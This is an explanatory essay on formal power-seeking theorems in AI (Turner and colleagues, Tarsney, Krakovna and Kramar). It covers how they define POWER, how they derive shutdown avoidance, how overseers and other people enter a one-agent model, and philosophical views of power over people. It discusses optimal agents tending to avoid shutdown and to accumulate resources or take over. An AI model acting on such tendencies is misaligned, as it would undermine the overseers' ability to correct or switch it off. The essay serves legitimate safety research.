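# How formal power-seeking theorems treat other agents in the environment

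## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and what do they call power?

Power-seeking theorems state conditions under which most of the goals an agent could have would lead it to keep many options open, for instance by staying switched on. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved the best known of these theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). They wanted to clarify a dispute between researchers who expected highly intelligent AI systems to seek power whatever their objectives and others who thought this expectation projected human instincts onto machines. Philosophers and AI researchers now cite the theorems in debates over whether advanced AI would take control away from people. However, the underlying model contains a single agent, and people can enter it only as part of that agent's surroundings. How relevant the theorems are to the debate depends on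 how they define power and what they mean by "most goals".

The informal idea behind the theorems, known as instrumental convergence, is older than they are. Stephen Omohundro, in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), argued that agents with very different final goals would share many intermediate ones, because some things help with almost any goal. Self-preservation is the usual example, since an agent that no longer exists can't pursue its goals. Omohundro called it a drive of goal-directed systems and Bostrom a convergent instrumental value, as *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) records. Neither made much explicit use of the concept of power. According to Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), later writers grouped survival, resources and information under that heading. Alexander Turner's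 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), states the resulting thesis that gaining power and resources is the best way to pursue most objectives.

### The model

Turner and colleagues work with a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of decision-making over time. Theirs has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after an action in a given state. A state describes the whole situation at one moment. In a video game, it would include the position of every figure on the screen. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state and represents a goal the agent might have. For example, an agent that cares only about being in one place has a reward of 1 there and 0 everywhere else.

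The model adds up the agent's rewards over time, giving a reward t steps ahead the weight γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10 at γ = 0.9 and to 100 at γ = 0.99, so a higher γ means a more patient agent. The value of a policy from a given state is the discounted total the agent can expect from following it. The optimal value is the most that any policy achieves from that state, and a policy is optimal if it achieves this from every state. In the paper, optimal policies stand in for highly intelligent behaviour.

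Turner and colleagues fix the states, actions and transition function of an MDP and let the reward function vary, whereas most work on MDPs fixes a reward function and looks for a good policy. From a given starting state, each policy determines how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. A list of these amounts describes one possible future, and the set of these lists, one for each policy, formally represents the agent's options. A policy's value is the sum of each state's reward multiplied by the discounted time the agent spends there.

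The paper's running example is a small map. From the starting state, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state, which it can never leave. The right branch leads to two states, and the agent can stay in either indefinitely or move between them. The left branch also leads to two states, but the agent can stay in only one of them and has to go back from the other at the next step.

### POWER as average optimal value

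Among the many philosophical accounts of power, Turner and colleagues choose what they call the dispositional view, on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value of a state measures how well the agent can do at one goal from there. Its average over many goals then measures how well the agent can do at goals in general. The average runs over a probability distribution of reward functions. With V(s, R) for the optimal value of state s under reward function R, and R(s) for the reward of s itself, the definition reads:

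POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [ V(s, R) − R(s) ]

POWER leaves out R(s) because the agent collects that reward just by starting in s, whatever it chooses to do, so the reward doesn't reflect control over the future. The weights on the remaining rewards, γ + γ² + γ³ + …, add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ makes the weights add up to 1. POWER is therefore an average reward per step, and if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, so does POWER.

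Suppose that each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. In the terminal state the agent receives the same reward x at every step, for a value of x/(1 − γ). Subtracting the first x leaves xγ/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives x. The average draw is 1/2, so the terminal state has a POWER of 1/2. In one of the right-hand states the agent can stay there or move to the neighboring state and stay there, so an optimal policy yields the larger of two draws forever, which averages 2/3. If the agent can reach and stay in any of three states within one step, POWER is 3/4. For n such states it is n/(n + 1), because the largest of n draws falls below y with probability yⁿ. Each additional option adds less than the one before, and the tenth raises POWER by less than 0.01.

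The left-hand side of the map shows that POWER depends on more than the number of reachable states. From the left-hand state that allows staying, the agent can also reach two states, but it can occupy the second only at every other step. POWER there is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 at γ = 0.9, which lies between the terminal state's 1/2 and the right-hand side's 2/3. Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to an older measure, empowerment, partly because POWER is sensitive to how the agent can combine and time its visits. Empowerment measures the statistical dependence between an agent's actions and what it observes a fixed number of steps later. The choice of that number is arbitrary, and in one of their examples empowerment oscillates forever as the number grows.

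In the paper, an action seeks POWER relative to another action when the states it leads to have at least as high an expected POWER. A further result limits how much POWER can differ between some states. If the agent can move from either of two states to the other in one step with certainty, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 at γ = 0.99. A patient agent therefore gains or loses little POWER from a move it can undo at once, and the large differences come from moves it cannot undo.

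The definition also credits the agent with everything that some policy would achieve, even if the agent could not find that policy. Turner and colleagues observe that it would be odd to say a lottery player has the power to win just because one of the available tickets will win. In an appendix, they define a variant that uses the best policies the agent knows instead of the optimal ones. Their example has five final states, two of which can each be reached only by one action among an astronomically large number of others. When rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent is fully patient, its power at the starting state is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 if it has found the three easy states and 5/6 if it knows all five. The main theorems use the original definition, which assumes the agent knows everything about its environment.

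### What "most goals" means

All these numbers depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution puts all its weight on the goal of being in the terminal state, the terminal state has the highest POWER on the map. To argue that some states offer more power than others without relying on one particular distribution, Turner and colleagues permute the reward functions, keeping the same rewards but assigning them to different states. They then ask how many of the permutations favour one state or action over another, and they compare this to a vote.

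Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give the smallest instructive case, which they take from the video game Pac-Man. The player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and end up with either an apple or a cherry. With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 there are six ways to assign them:

| Death | Apple | Cherry | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
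| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

Four of the six assignments make survival optimal because survival can lead to two outcomes and the alternative to only one. Any other three distinct numbers would give the same count. The argument does not assume that the agent wants to live.

The general argument needs no counting of outcomes, only a relabelled copy. Take two states s and s′ and suppose that some exchange of state names, φ, turns every possible future from s′ into a possible future from s. On the map above, exchanging the left-hand pair of states for the right-hand pair does this. Now take any reward function R under which s′ has the higher optimal value, and exchange the rewards in the same way to get a new function φR. From s the agent can follow the copied futures and collect under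 φR whatever it would have collected from s′ under R. From s′, the best it can get under φR is what the copied futures were worth under R, and those were among the options at s all along. So

V(s, φR) ≥ V(s′, R) > V(s, R) ≥ V(s′, φR)

and φR favours s. If R gives 1 to each of the two left-hand states and 0 to all others, for example, the left is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the right nothing, and after the exchange the positions are reversed. Every reward function that favours s′ has a partner of this kind that favours s. No two of them share a partner, because exchanging the names a second time restores the original. Hence the permutations that favour s′ can never outnumber those that favour s. The same pairing works for POWER, with whole distributions of reward functions in the place of single ones. Where rewards are independent draws from one distribution, permuting changes nothing, the vote has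 a single voter, and s has at least as much POWER outright.

"Most" is thus weaker here than in ordinary speech. The theorem ignores ties and counts an even split among the remaining permutations as "most". If s also has a useful option without a counterpart at s′, the theorem guarantees that, for at least one reward function, strictly more permutations favor s than s′. It does not guarantee this for every reward function or say how large the majority is. For example, a reward function that gives every state the same reward still produces a tie. The theorem also counts all permutations equally, although designers choose reward functions for a purpose and are far more likely to write some permutations than others, as Turner and colleagues concede. Later writers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation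 Question*, draws on the theorem to claim that "almost all" reward functions in a broad class lead an optimal agent to avoid shutdown. In mathematics, "almost all" means that the exceptions have probability zero, but in the Pac-Man case they make up a third.

### The two main results and shutdown

The first main result is about keeping options open. Suppose the futures available after one action contain a relabelled copy of the futures available after another, as they do for going right and going left on the map. Then for at least half of the permutations, in the sense just given, the action with more options leads to at least as much POWER. It is also at least as likely to be optimal. The claim about POWER requires that the agent cannot return to the fork after taking the branch with fewer options. The claim about optimality requires that the agent can enter each branch only through the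 matching action at the fork. The result holds at every discount rate. Turner and colleagues suggest that it explains why an optimal robot would tend not to smash a vase straight away, since breaking the vase leaves strictly fewer futures available.

The first result is hard to apply because a relabelled copy has to match the original step by step, including the order and timing of visits, and few realistic environments are so regular. The second result avoids this by looking only at the long run. At γ = 1 the agent cares about its average reward per step, so what happens before it settles into its final pattern of behaviour doesn't affect the average. Each long-run outcome is a list of the shares of time the agent spends in the various states once it has settled down. If one set of these outcomes contains a relabelled copy of another, and neither overlaps with the remaining outcomes that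 could be worth having, then for most reward functions optimal policies are at least as likely to end up in the larger set. The result is meant for cases like a robot in a building with three similar rooms, where the long-run outcomes divide into three matching groups, one for each room.

A tendency to avoid shutdown follows as a corollary. Let the smaller set hold one outcome, staying for ever in one state, and let the larger set hold all the others. As long as the agent could also settle in some other single state, most reward functions do not favour staying in the first. With a third such state, the majority is strict for at least some of them. This alone shows only that an optimal robot tends not to stay for ever in a given spot, though it may still pass through. But modellers often represent shutdown or destruction as a terminal state, which an agent cannot pass through, so avoiding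 it in the long run means avoiding it altogether. In Pac-Man, a step into the ghost ends the game, while other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes within reach. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to dodge the ghost, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

This result brought the theorems into discussions of AI risk because it suggests that designers could not count on switching off a misbehaving agent. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, without proof, that optimal policies would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents present. In his dissertation, Turner likewise separates the conditions he proves from his prediction that most formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI reason to take over the world. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, denies that the proofs establish a claim strong enough to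 support such predictions.

### When the best action is not the one with more POWER

Although POWER is average optimal value and optimal agents go where the value is, the theorems are not true by definition, because an optimal agent can be more likely to move to the state with less POWER. Turner and colleagues show this with a small counterexample in which the agent chooses between moving north and moving north-east. With independent uniform rewards and γ = 1, the northern state has a POWER of 3/4 and the north-eastern one has 2/3. Yet moving north is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, and moving north-east with a probability of 2/3.

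A map with three states, A, B and C, yields the same numbers. The agent can stay in any of them for ever. It starts next to A and B, and one-way paths lead from A to B and from B to C. A has a POWER of 3/4 because all three final states can be reached from it, and B has 2/3 because only B and C can. But the agent has a reason to enter A only if A has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three. For most goals B or C is best, and going through A, the state with more POWER, adds a step and gains nothing.

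POWER and the probability of being optimal can disagree because they summarise the same rewards differently. POWER is a mean, so it reflects how much the agent stands to gain from an option, even one it would seldom use. The probability of being optimal reflects only how often the option is best. The two measures agree when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other. The branch with the larger set then tends both to have more POWER and to be optimal. Turner and colleagues think such cases are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions. In other cases, proving that an action gains POWER does not prove that it is optimal for most goals.

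### Later theorems

The original results cover only optimal policies in finite environments that the agent observes completely. Turner and Tadepalli drop the optimality requirement and consider any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a reward function, and returns a choice. They call a procedure retargetable if permuting the parameter can change its choice from one in the smaller set of outcomes to one in the larger set. If n permutations do this and always produce different parameters, then in every family of permuted parameters, those that lead to the larger set outnumber the others by at least n to one. This quantifies "most", which the first paper could not do. The condition is easy to meet, though a procedure that always picks death fails it. A procedure that picks one of the three Pac-Man outcomes at random meets it, and so counts as tending to survive under the theorem even though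 it pursues nothing. Retargetability can also depend on skill. A learning algorithm too weak to find its way out of the first room in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge is not retargetable to outcomes beyond that room, and Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit the agent's behaviour in training, because developers do not pick goals at random from all possible ones. If an agent learned to reach a coin at the end of each level of a game, its goal may be to reach coins or to reach the end, and its behaviour on those levels fits both. The theorem concerns a new situation where the agent can shut down or carry on. Swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of another state the agent never met in training leaves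 its past behaviour optimal, so the swapped goal also fits. If a sufficiently patient agent could reach and revisit n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit favour avoiding shutdown, or nine in ten when n is 9. The result assumes that the agent learns a goal at all, that training selects this goal at random from those that fit, that rewards are never negative, and that no state from training is reachable from the new situation.

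The newest theorems in this line are Tarsney's. He replaces MDPs with decision trees, in which the agent makes a finite series of choices interrupted by chance events and cares only about the final outcome. An agent's power at a point in the tree is the set of lotteries, or probability distributions over outcomes, that it can bring about from there. Goals are random utility functions, and Tarsney assumes only that the randomness treats all outcomes alike, excludes no region of possible goals and almost never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. If one branch offers all the lotteries of another and some more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the larger set extends the smaller one in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the agent chooses the richer branch with probability 1. If the richer branch contains only a relabelled copy of the poorer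 one, the agent is guaranteed only to be at least as likely to choose the richer branch, much as in the original theorems. It is still more likely to do so if the copy lies wholly in the interior of the larger set.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of all possible situations by power can predict, for every pair, which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves even odds between the other two. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, leaving 1/5 for each of the others. An agent that finds one outcome terrible and the other two fine takes the first branch, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that finds only one outcome worth having takes the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Which branch offers more power therefore depends on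 the kind of goals one expects agents to have, and the theorems assume no knowledge of that. This matters less for an agent that can gain near-absolute power, since being able to bring about almost any outcome suits almost any goal. It matters most in a world of many agents, where every attempt to gain power carries risks and rules out other options. Tarsney leaves open when one agent's gain in power comes at the expense of another's.

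## Where do other people appear in a model with one agent?

A Markov decision process has only one agent, so a person in that agent's environment can appear only in the states and the transition function. Modellers can put the person there by starting with a two-agent model and averaging over the person's actions. This is exact under certain conditions, which the ghosts in Pac-Man meet but people often don't.

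### Folding a second agent into the transition function

With two agents, the next state depends on what both of them do. Write T₂(s′ | s, a, b) for the probability that state s′ follows state s when the first agent takes action a and the second takes action b. Suppose that the second agent is a person who takes action b in state s with probability π(b | s). Averaging over everything the person might do gives

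T(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) × T₂(s′ | s, a, b)

The sum runs over all of the person's actions, so the result does not depend on b. For each state and action of the first agent, the probabilities of the next states still add up to 1, so T is an ordinary transition function for one agent.

A robot is in front of a closed door with a person on the other side. The robot can wait or push. At the same moment, the person either opens the door, with probability 0.75, or ignores the robot. If the person opens the door, the robot gets in. If the person ignores the robot, waiting achieves nothing and pushing works with probability 0.6.

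| Robot's action | Chance of getting in if the person opens | Chance if the person ignores the door | Chance after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Push | 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |

In the one-agent model, the robot faces a door that lets it in 75% of the time if it waits and 90% of the time if it pushes (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6). The model represents the person only through those two probabilities. If the person opened the door only a quarter of the time, the probabilities would change to 25% and 70%.

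Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, describe the same step for any number of players. They write that once the policies of all players but one are given, the remaining player can treat the others as "part of the environment". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a general version, in which fixing some agents' policies leaves a model with fewer agents.

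Turner applied the step to Tic-Tac-Toe in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal essay on the theorems. The agent plays O, and a fixed policy built into the game determines the opponent's reply to each move. In one position, five of the agent's moves end the game, and a sixth keeps five other final boards within reach. With independent uniform rewards and a patient agent, the sixth move is optimal half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. Turner confirmed to a reader that the opponent plays perfectly, and added that most of the agents in the model do not have the usual goal of winning. The opponent still plays to win, even when the agent's goal may only be to reach a particular final board.

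### What the step assumes

The formula contains a single π, so it assumes that the person's policy stays the same over time, depends only on the current state, and would be the same whatever policy or goal the agent had. The person can still react to the agent, because the agent's actions change the state and the person can act differently in different states. For example, someone who locks the door after seeing the agent knock over a vase satisfies all three conditions, provided the state includes the broken vase.

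Pac-Man fits a one-agent model well because rules in the game's code move the ghosts. Turner and colleagues count the ghosts among the game's dynamics, which they hold fixed while they vary the reward function, so a player who wants cherries meets the same ghosts as a player who wants points. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner stresses that the next state may depend only on the present state and action. If a ghost's next turn depended on a hidden timer, the modeller would have to add the timer to the state, and the one-agent model would then describe the game exactly.

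People depart from each of these conditions. They learn, so their policies change. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) calls fixed transition probabilities the key assumption of MDPs. *MAT-Agent* (2025), which averages over the other agents in a group of learning programs, calls the resulting dynamics only "temporarily stationary", because they stay the same only while the other agents keep their policies. People also act on what they remember. Knott and colleagues tested agents in a game based on *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. A partner who is standing still may be thinking or may have left the keyboard, and the agent can tell which only by remembering how long the partner has been still. The same paper notes that people often change their behaviour in response to an agent's deployment.

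### When people respond to the goal

For the power-seeking theorems, the most important assumption is that other people's policies do not depend on the agent's goal. The theorems compare reward functions while holding the transition function fixed. When the transition function includes people's behavior, this comparison assumes that people would treat agents with different goals alike. But people often treat others according to what they think those others want.

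In a small example, an agent can go left, to one final state, or right, where it can choose between two. The agent is fully patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. If rewards are independent and uniform, each final state has a 1/3 chance of being the best, so going right has a 2/3 chance of being optimal. Now suppose an overseer can read the agent's reward function. If the agent's favourite state is on the right and the agent goes right, the overseer diverts it to the left-hand state. Otherwise, the overseer does not intervene.

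With rewards of 10, 5 and 0 there are six assignments. Exchanging the two right-hand rewards makes no difference, so each row below stands for two of them:

| Reward on the left | Rewards on the right | Going left yields | Going right yields, no overseer | Going right yields, with overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

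Without the overseer, going right is better under four of the six reward assignments, and going left is better under the other two. With the overseer, going left is better under two, and the other four are ties. Averaged over uniform rewards, going right yields 2/3 without the overseer and 5/12 with it, while going left yields 1/2.

The proof fails at the step where it swaps rewards between states. A reward function that gives 10 to the left-hand state favours left. If that reward is swapped with the one on a right-hand state, then according to the proof the agent can collect on the right what it would have collected on the left. But the overseer also reads the new reward function and diverts the agent, so the swapped goal does not favour right. Folding the overseer into the transition function is still correct for any one goal, because the overseer has a definite response to that goal. But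 an agent rewarded for the left-hand state and an agent rewarded for a right-hand state have different transition functions, and the theorems don't cover comparisons between them.

This result depends on the overseer never failing. If it succeeded in only nine attempts out of ten, going right would be strictly better for the same two thirds of reward functions as without an overseer, although the agent would gain only a tenth as much by it. Averaged over all reward functions, going right would be worth about 0.44, still less than the 1/2 for going left. An overseer's response to an agent's goal can also favor the larger set of options. If the overseer instead sent agents to the right whenever they went left and preferred the left-hand state, going right would be at least as good as going left for every goal.

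How often people can respond in this way depends on what they know. If a system's designers wrote its reward function, they know it before the system acts and can arrange its surroundings accordingly. If training has given the system a goal that nobody can read, people have to respond to its behaviour instead, and a one-agent model can often accommodate that kind of response.

### Which responses fit into the state

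If the person's behaviour depends on the past, the modeller can add the person's memory to the state. Suppose someone opens the door for the robot until it pushes past them, then never opens it again. The state must then record both the robot's position and whether it has pushed past the person, because both affect what happens next. The formula applies to this state unchanged.

A person's beliefs can go into the state in the same way if they start out the same for every goal and change only through what the person observes. For example, an overseer might start with a probability of 2/3 that the agent's favourite state is on the right, and update it by a fixed rule while watching the agent. The overseer then treats two agents that behave identically in the same way, even if their goals differ. The probability summarises the past, and the modeller can include it in the state like the position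 of a ghost. But if the overseer has read the reward function, its beliefs about the two agents differ before either has moved.

If the state includes people's memories or beliefs, the theorems may no longer apply, or the outcomes they count may change. The original theorems require that the agent observes the whole state, but robots do not usually see what people remember or believe. Knott and colleagues therefore treat other players' history-dependent policies as a hidden part of the state. A larger state can also have more outcomes to which a reward function can give different rewards. If the agent in the left-right example can reach either right-hand state politely or by pushing past someone who will remember it, the right has four final states instead of two, although the number of places is the same. The probability that going right is optimal then rises from 2/3 to 4/5.

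Turner discusses an extreme case in *MDPs are not subjective*, in which a student records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the blog, the map becomes a tree on which every state has the same POWER. He once thought this showed that the theorems depend on arbitrary modelling choices. He now argues that the agent's design and the task determine what counts as a state. This answers the worry about the blog, but it also means that a person's memory belongs in the model only if the agent's inputs register it, however much that memory affects what happens next.

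Some people respond to an agent's policy before they have seen it act. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. On any given day, a car does better to drive carefully because this prevents accidents. But once other drivers know that such cars are always careful, those drivers cut them off. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two actions. If an agent takes the bold action with probability p, that action yields 10p on average and the cautious one yields 5 + 10p, so caution is better by 5 whatever p is. But the policy's average yield is 5 + 5p, so an agent that is always bold gets 10 and one that is always cautious gets 5.

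When the environment responds to a policy, "optimal" can mean two things. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call a policy performatively optimal if it does best once the environment has responded to it, and performatively stable if it is the best reply to the environment it has brought about. In Bell and colleagues' example, always acting boldly is optimal and always acting cautiously is stable. They prove that if a learning agent estimates the value of each action, explores enough and settles on a policy, that policy must be a best reply to the conditions it creates, so in their example the agent could settle only on caution. To model responses that take time, Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2024), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments*, let the environment depend on its own earlier dynamics as well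 as on the policy. Most research on reinforcement learning ignores such effects, according to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

Memory cannot capture a response that comes before the first action, but a response to the policy affects the theorems less than a response to the goal. If people's responses change only the transitions, each policy still leads to one future, given how people respond to it. The set of these futures is the same for every reward function, so exchanging rewards works as before if "optimal" means performatively optimal. If the futures that begin with going right contain a relabelled copy of those that begin with going left, going right is still optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as going left. But modellers can no longer find the best policy by choosing the best action in each state separately.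 Bell and colleagues show that the equation behind this method fails, and that in some cases every optimal policy must randomise. The same reasoning covers the extended environments in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021), which can simulate the agent and react to what it would do, as long as the simulation reveals only the agent's behaviour.

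In these cases, unlike with the goal-reading overseer, the agent could get a different response by adopting a different policy. That overseer responds to the preference itself, so an agent whose favourite state lies on the right cannot escape the overseer by behaving like an agent that prefers the left.

A modeller could write the agent's goal into the state and still have an MDP in form, but the theorems would not show how agents with different goals would fare when people know what each of them wants. Each state would consist of a place and a label for the goal, and the transition function could depend on the label. An agent never moves between states with different labels, so the states fall into separate pieces, one for each goal. Within each piece, only the labelled goal describes a real agent. The theorems' majority would also count all the other reward functions on that piece, including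 those of agents that want the right-hand state while the overseer believes they want the left.

### What Turner and colleagues say about other agents

The abstract of the 2021 paper claims that optimal policies tend to seek "power over the environment", which is what the theorems cover. The phrase can also suggest power over people, since anyone else in the model is part of the environment. A draft introduction that Turner posted under his essay warned that AI systems might seek power over humans "as part of their environment". The published introduction says that power-seeking agents might gain power over humans. It cites a thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky in which an agent set to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, turns the planet and everyone on it into computing resources.

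In their discussion, after covering shutdown, Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results and conjecture that very patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". The theorems define neither resources nor detriment to another agent. A person modeled as part of the transition function has a policy but no reward function, and so has no POWER for the agent to reduce. Stating the conjecture formally would require giving the other agents goals of their own.

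The paper acknowledges part of this gap. It reports earlier experiments with empowerment, a measure of how strongly an agent's actions influence what it later observes. In games with a human player, agents that minimised the human's empowerment behaved like adversaries, while agents that maximised it were helpful. These agents had the human's empowerment as their objective, so the experiments are evidence about what happens when an agent disempowers someone, but not about whether an agent with some other goal would do so. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet have a formal account of whether, when or why seeking POWER leaves others with less power. Turner's essay also lists harm to other agents among the things the results do not prove.

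The essay's conclusion makes a bolder claim. Turner writes that an agent's best course is unlikely to run through the relatively small part of the future in which it cooperates with humans, and that the results formalize this hunch. The theorems support this claim only if people would offer every agent the same futures whatever its goal. In a review of the essay, the alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more basic objection, that the states of an MDP have no parts. This makes it hard to describe several agents competing for the same resources, or even to say which part of the world an agent controls. Turner agreed with this criticism in his reply.

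## How does power over people differ from power over things?

Whether an AI system that gains POWER also gains power over people depends on what power over a person is. In 1957 the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something that B "would not otherwise do", and much of the modern debate goes back to this definition. Parietti (2015), in *On the Concept of Power*, thinks it may still be the standard one. Dahl suggested measuring such power as the difference between two probabilities. If an employee stays late one day in ten without being asked and seven days in ten when her manager asks, the difference is 0.6.

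A light switch makes a difference too, since it changes the probability that a lamp is on from 0 to 1. Dahl excluded such cases by limiting his definition of power to people and human groups. But even between people, making a difference isn't enough for power. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (Abizadeh, 2025) describes an aspiring leader who orders people to march, and they loudly refuse. She has caused them to do something they would not otherwise have done, but she hasn't exercised power, because she didn't want them to refuse. Abizadeh concludes that an agent's power is at its core the capacity to obtain what the agent might want.

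Dahl's critics also pointed out that power over others often works without a visible command. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that powerful people can keep a question off the agenda, so that nobody votes on it. The political theorist Steven Lukes added that powerful people can influence which options others think they have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005), Lukes in 1974 saw all these accounts as versions of one idea, that A exercises power over B by affecting B against B's interests. He later accepted that power over someone can be harmless or even benefit them. For example, a teacher who makes a reluctant pupil learn to read benefits the pupil by using power over them.

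### Is power over only a kind of power to?

Other theorists start from what an agent can do. Thomas Hobbes described a person's power as the present means to obtain some future good, and Hanna Pitkin traced the word "power" to French and Latin verbs meaning "to be able". On this view, a swimmer who can cross a lake has the power to cross it, even if she never enters the water and nobody else lives nearby. Peter Morriss, and Lukes in his later work, therefore call power dispositional, meaning that it is a potential the agent may never use.

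Morriss argues that "power over" is a kind of "power to". Dahl defines power over someone by what A *can* get B to do, and to say that A can do this is to say that A has the power to do it. Parietti thinks this should have settled the matter. He adds that a power over someone that was not a power to do, obtain or prevent anything would not be power at all. Lukes came to accept that "power to" is the more basic notion, although he remained more interested in "power over". Keith Dowding also treats "power to" as more basic. He calls the ability to bring about outcomes "outcome power", and the ability to do so by changing other people's incentives "social power". For example, a highwayman who threatens to kill a traveller unless she hands over her money has the power to get the money, and he gets it by changing her incentives.

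Pansardi (2012), in *Power to and power over*, also argues for a single concept, but she does not reduce one kind of power to the other. She holds that in social life "power to" depends on other people as well, so the two phrases describe different aspects of the same facts. Abizadeh's example of lifting boulders fits her argument. Even this power depends partly on other people not being disposed to stop the lifter, as they might be if the boulders belonged to somebody. However, this describes life in a society with property. A castaway with nobody around to stop them can still lift boulders, so the dependence doesn't seem to be part of what "power to" means.

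Some feminist and critical theorists reject the reduction. Thomas Wartenberg holds that power over and power to are different concepts and that a single account of both is a mistake. Sources place Pitkin on both sides of this dispute. Parietti credits her with an early version of Morriss's argument, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists her with Wartenberg. Lukes originally objected that defining power as an ability hides the conflict in it, which is the reason most people study power. Iris Marion Young objected to treating power as something individuals possess in larger or smaller amounts. She saw it as a relation that exists only in what people do to one another and depends on the institutions around them.

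A landowner who wants his field harvested may own a machine, or he may have serfs who cannot refuse. If we list only the outcomes he can bring about, a harvested field appears on the list in both cases. The list leaves out the serfs, and so it leaves out what a critic of serfdom would want to discuss. Someone who thinks "power over" is a kind of "power to" can reply that the list should be more detailed. Getting these particular people to harvest the field is also an outcome, and the landowner with the machine may be unable to bring it about. This reply works only if the listed outcomes include what happens to the serfs, and even then the list doesn't show what the serfs themselves are able to do.

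Abizadeh has also proposed a grammar of social power. As Kolodny (2023) summarises it in *Partners and Patients*, an agent's social power over an outcome is the capacity to bring it about with the assistance of some agents and despite the resistance of others. Abizadeh uses this grammar to argue against a different reduction, the claim that all social power is power over others. A politician whose supporters willingly help her has social power without having to overcome any resistance from them. Kolodny objects that the grammar turns every power of an agent into social power, presumably because it allows for cases with no helpers or resisters. He proposes instead that social power is the capacity to bring about an outcome with the help of some people, thereby affecting others, whom he calls patients and who need not resist. On either proposal, a description of social power has to mention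 other people as well as the agent and what the agent can achieve.

### Domination and the kindly master

Many feminist theorists use "domination" for power over others that is unjust or oppressive. Philosophers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome, define it as a capacity to interfere in another's choices. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit wrote that one agent dominates another if it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in certain choices that the other is in a position to make. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he explained "arbitrary" in terms of control, so that an agent with the power to interfere in someone's choices dominates her if she does not control how the agent uses that power.

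The standard example is a slave whose kindly master lets her live where she likes, choose her work and marry whom she wants, and has no plans to change this. Pettit thinks she is still not free, because she has these choices only as long as the master remains well disposed. He could forbid her marriage tomorrow and she could do nothing about it, so she has reason to flatter him and to guess his wishes before he expresses them. If only interference made people unfree, she would be as free in these matters as her neighbours.

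Abizadeh discusses a real case of this kind, that of John Stuart Mill, who deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife. Mill may never have used this power, but Abizadeh thinks he had it because he would have got his way if he had wanted to. He could not give it up, because only a change in the law could have freed her. A master's power can also work without his doing anything. Abizadeh compares this to a mafia boss whose men do what they think he wants before he says anything. Abizadeh calls this "elicitory" power, whereas Brian Barry and Dowding would say that the boss is merely lucky.

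Interference can also occur without domination. In one of Pettit's examples, someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cupboard and tells the friend to return it only at a day's notice. If she asks for the key tonight, the friend will interfere with her choice by refusing. But the friend is acting on her instructions, and she can end the arrangement tomorrow.

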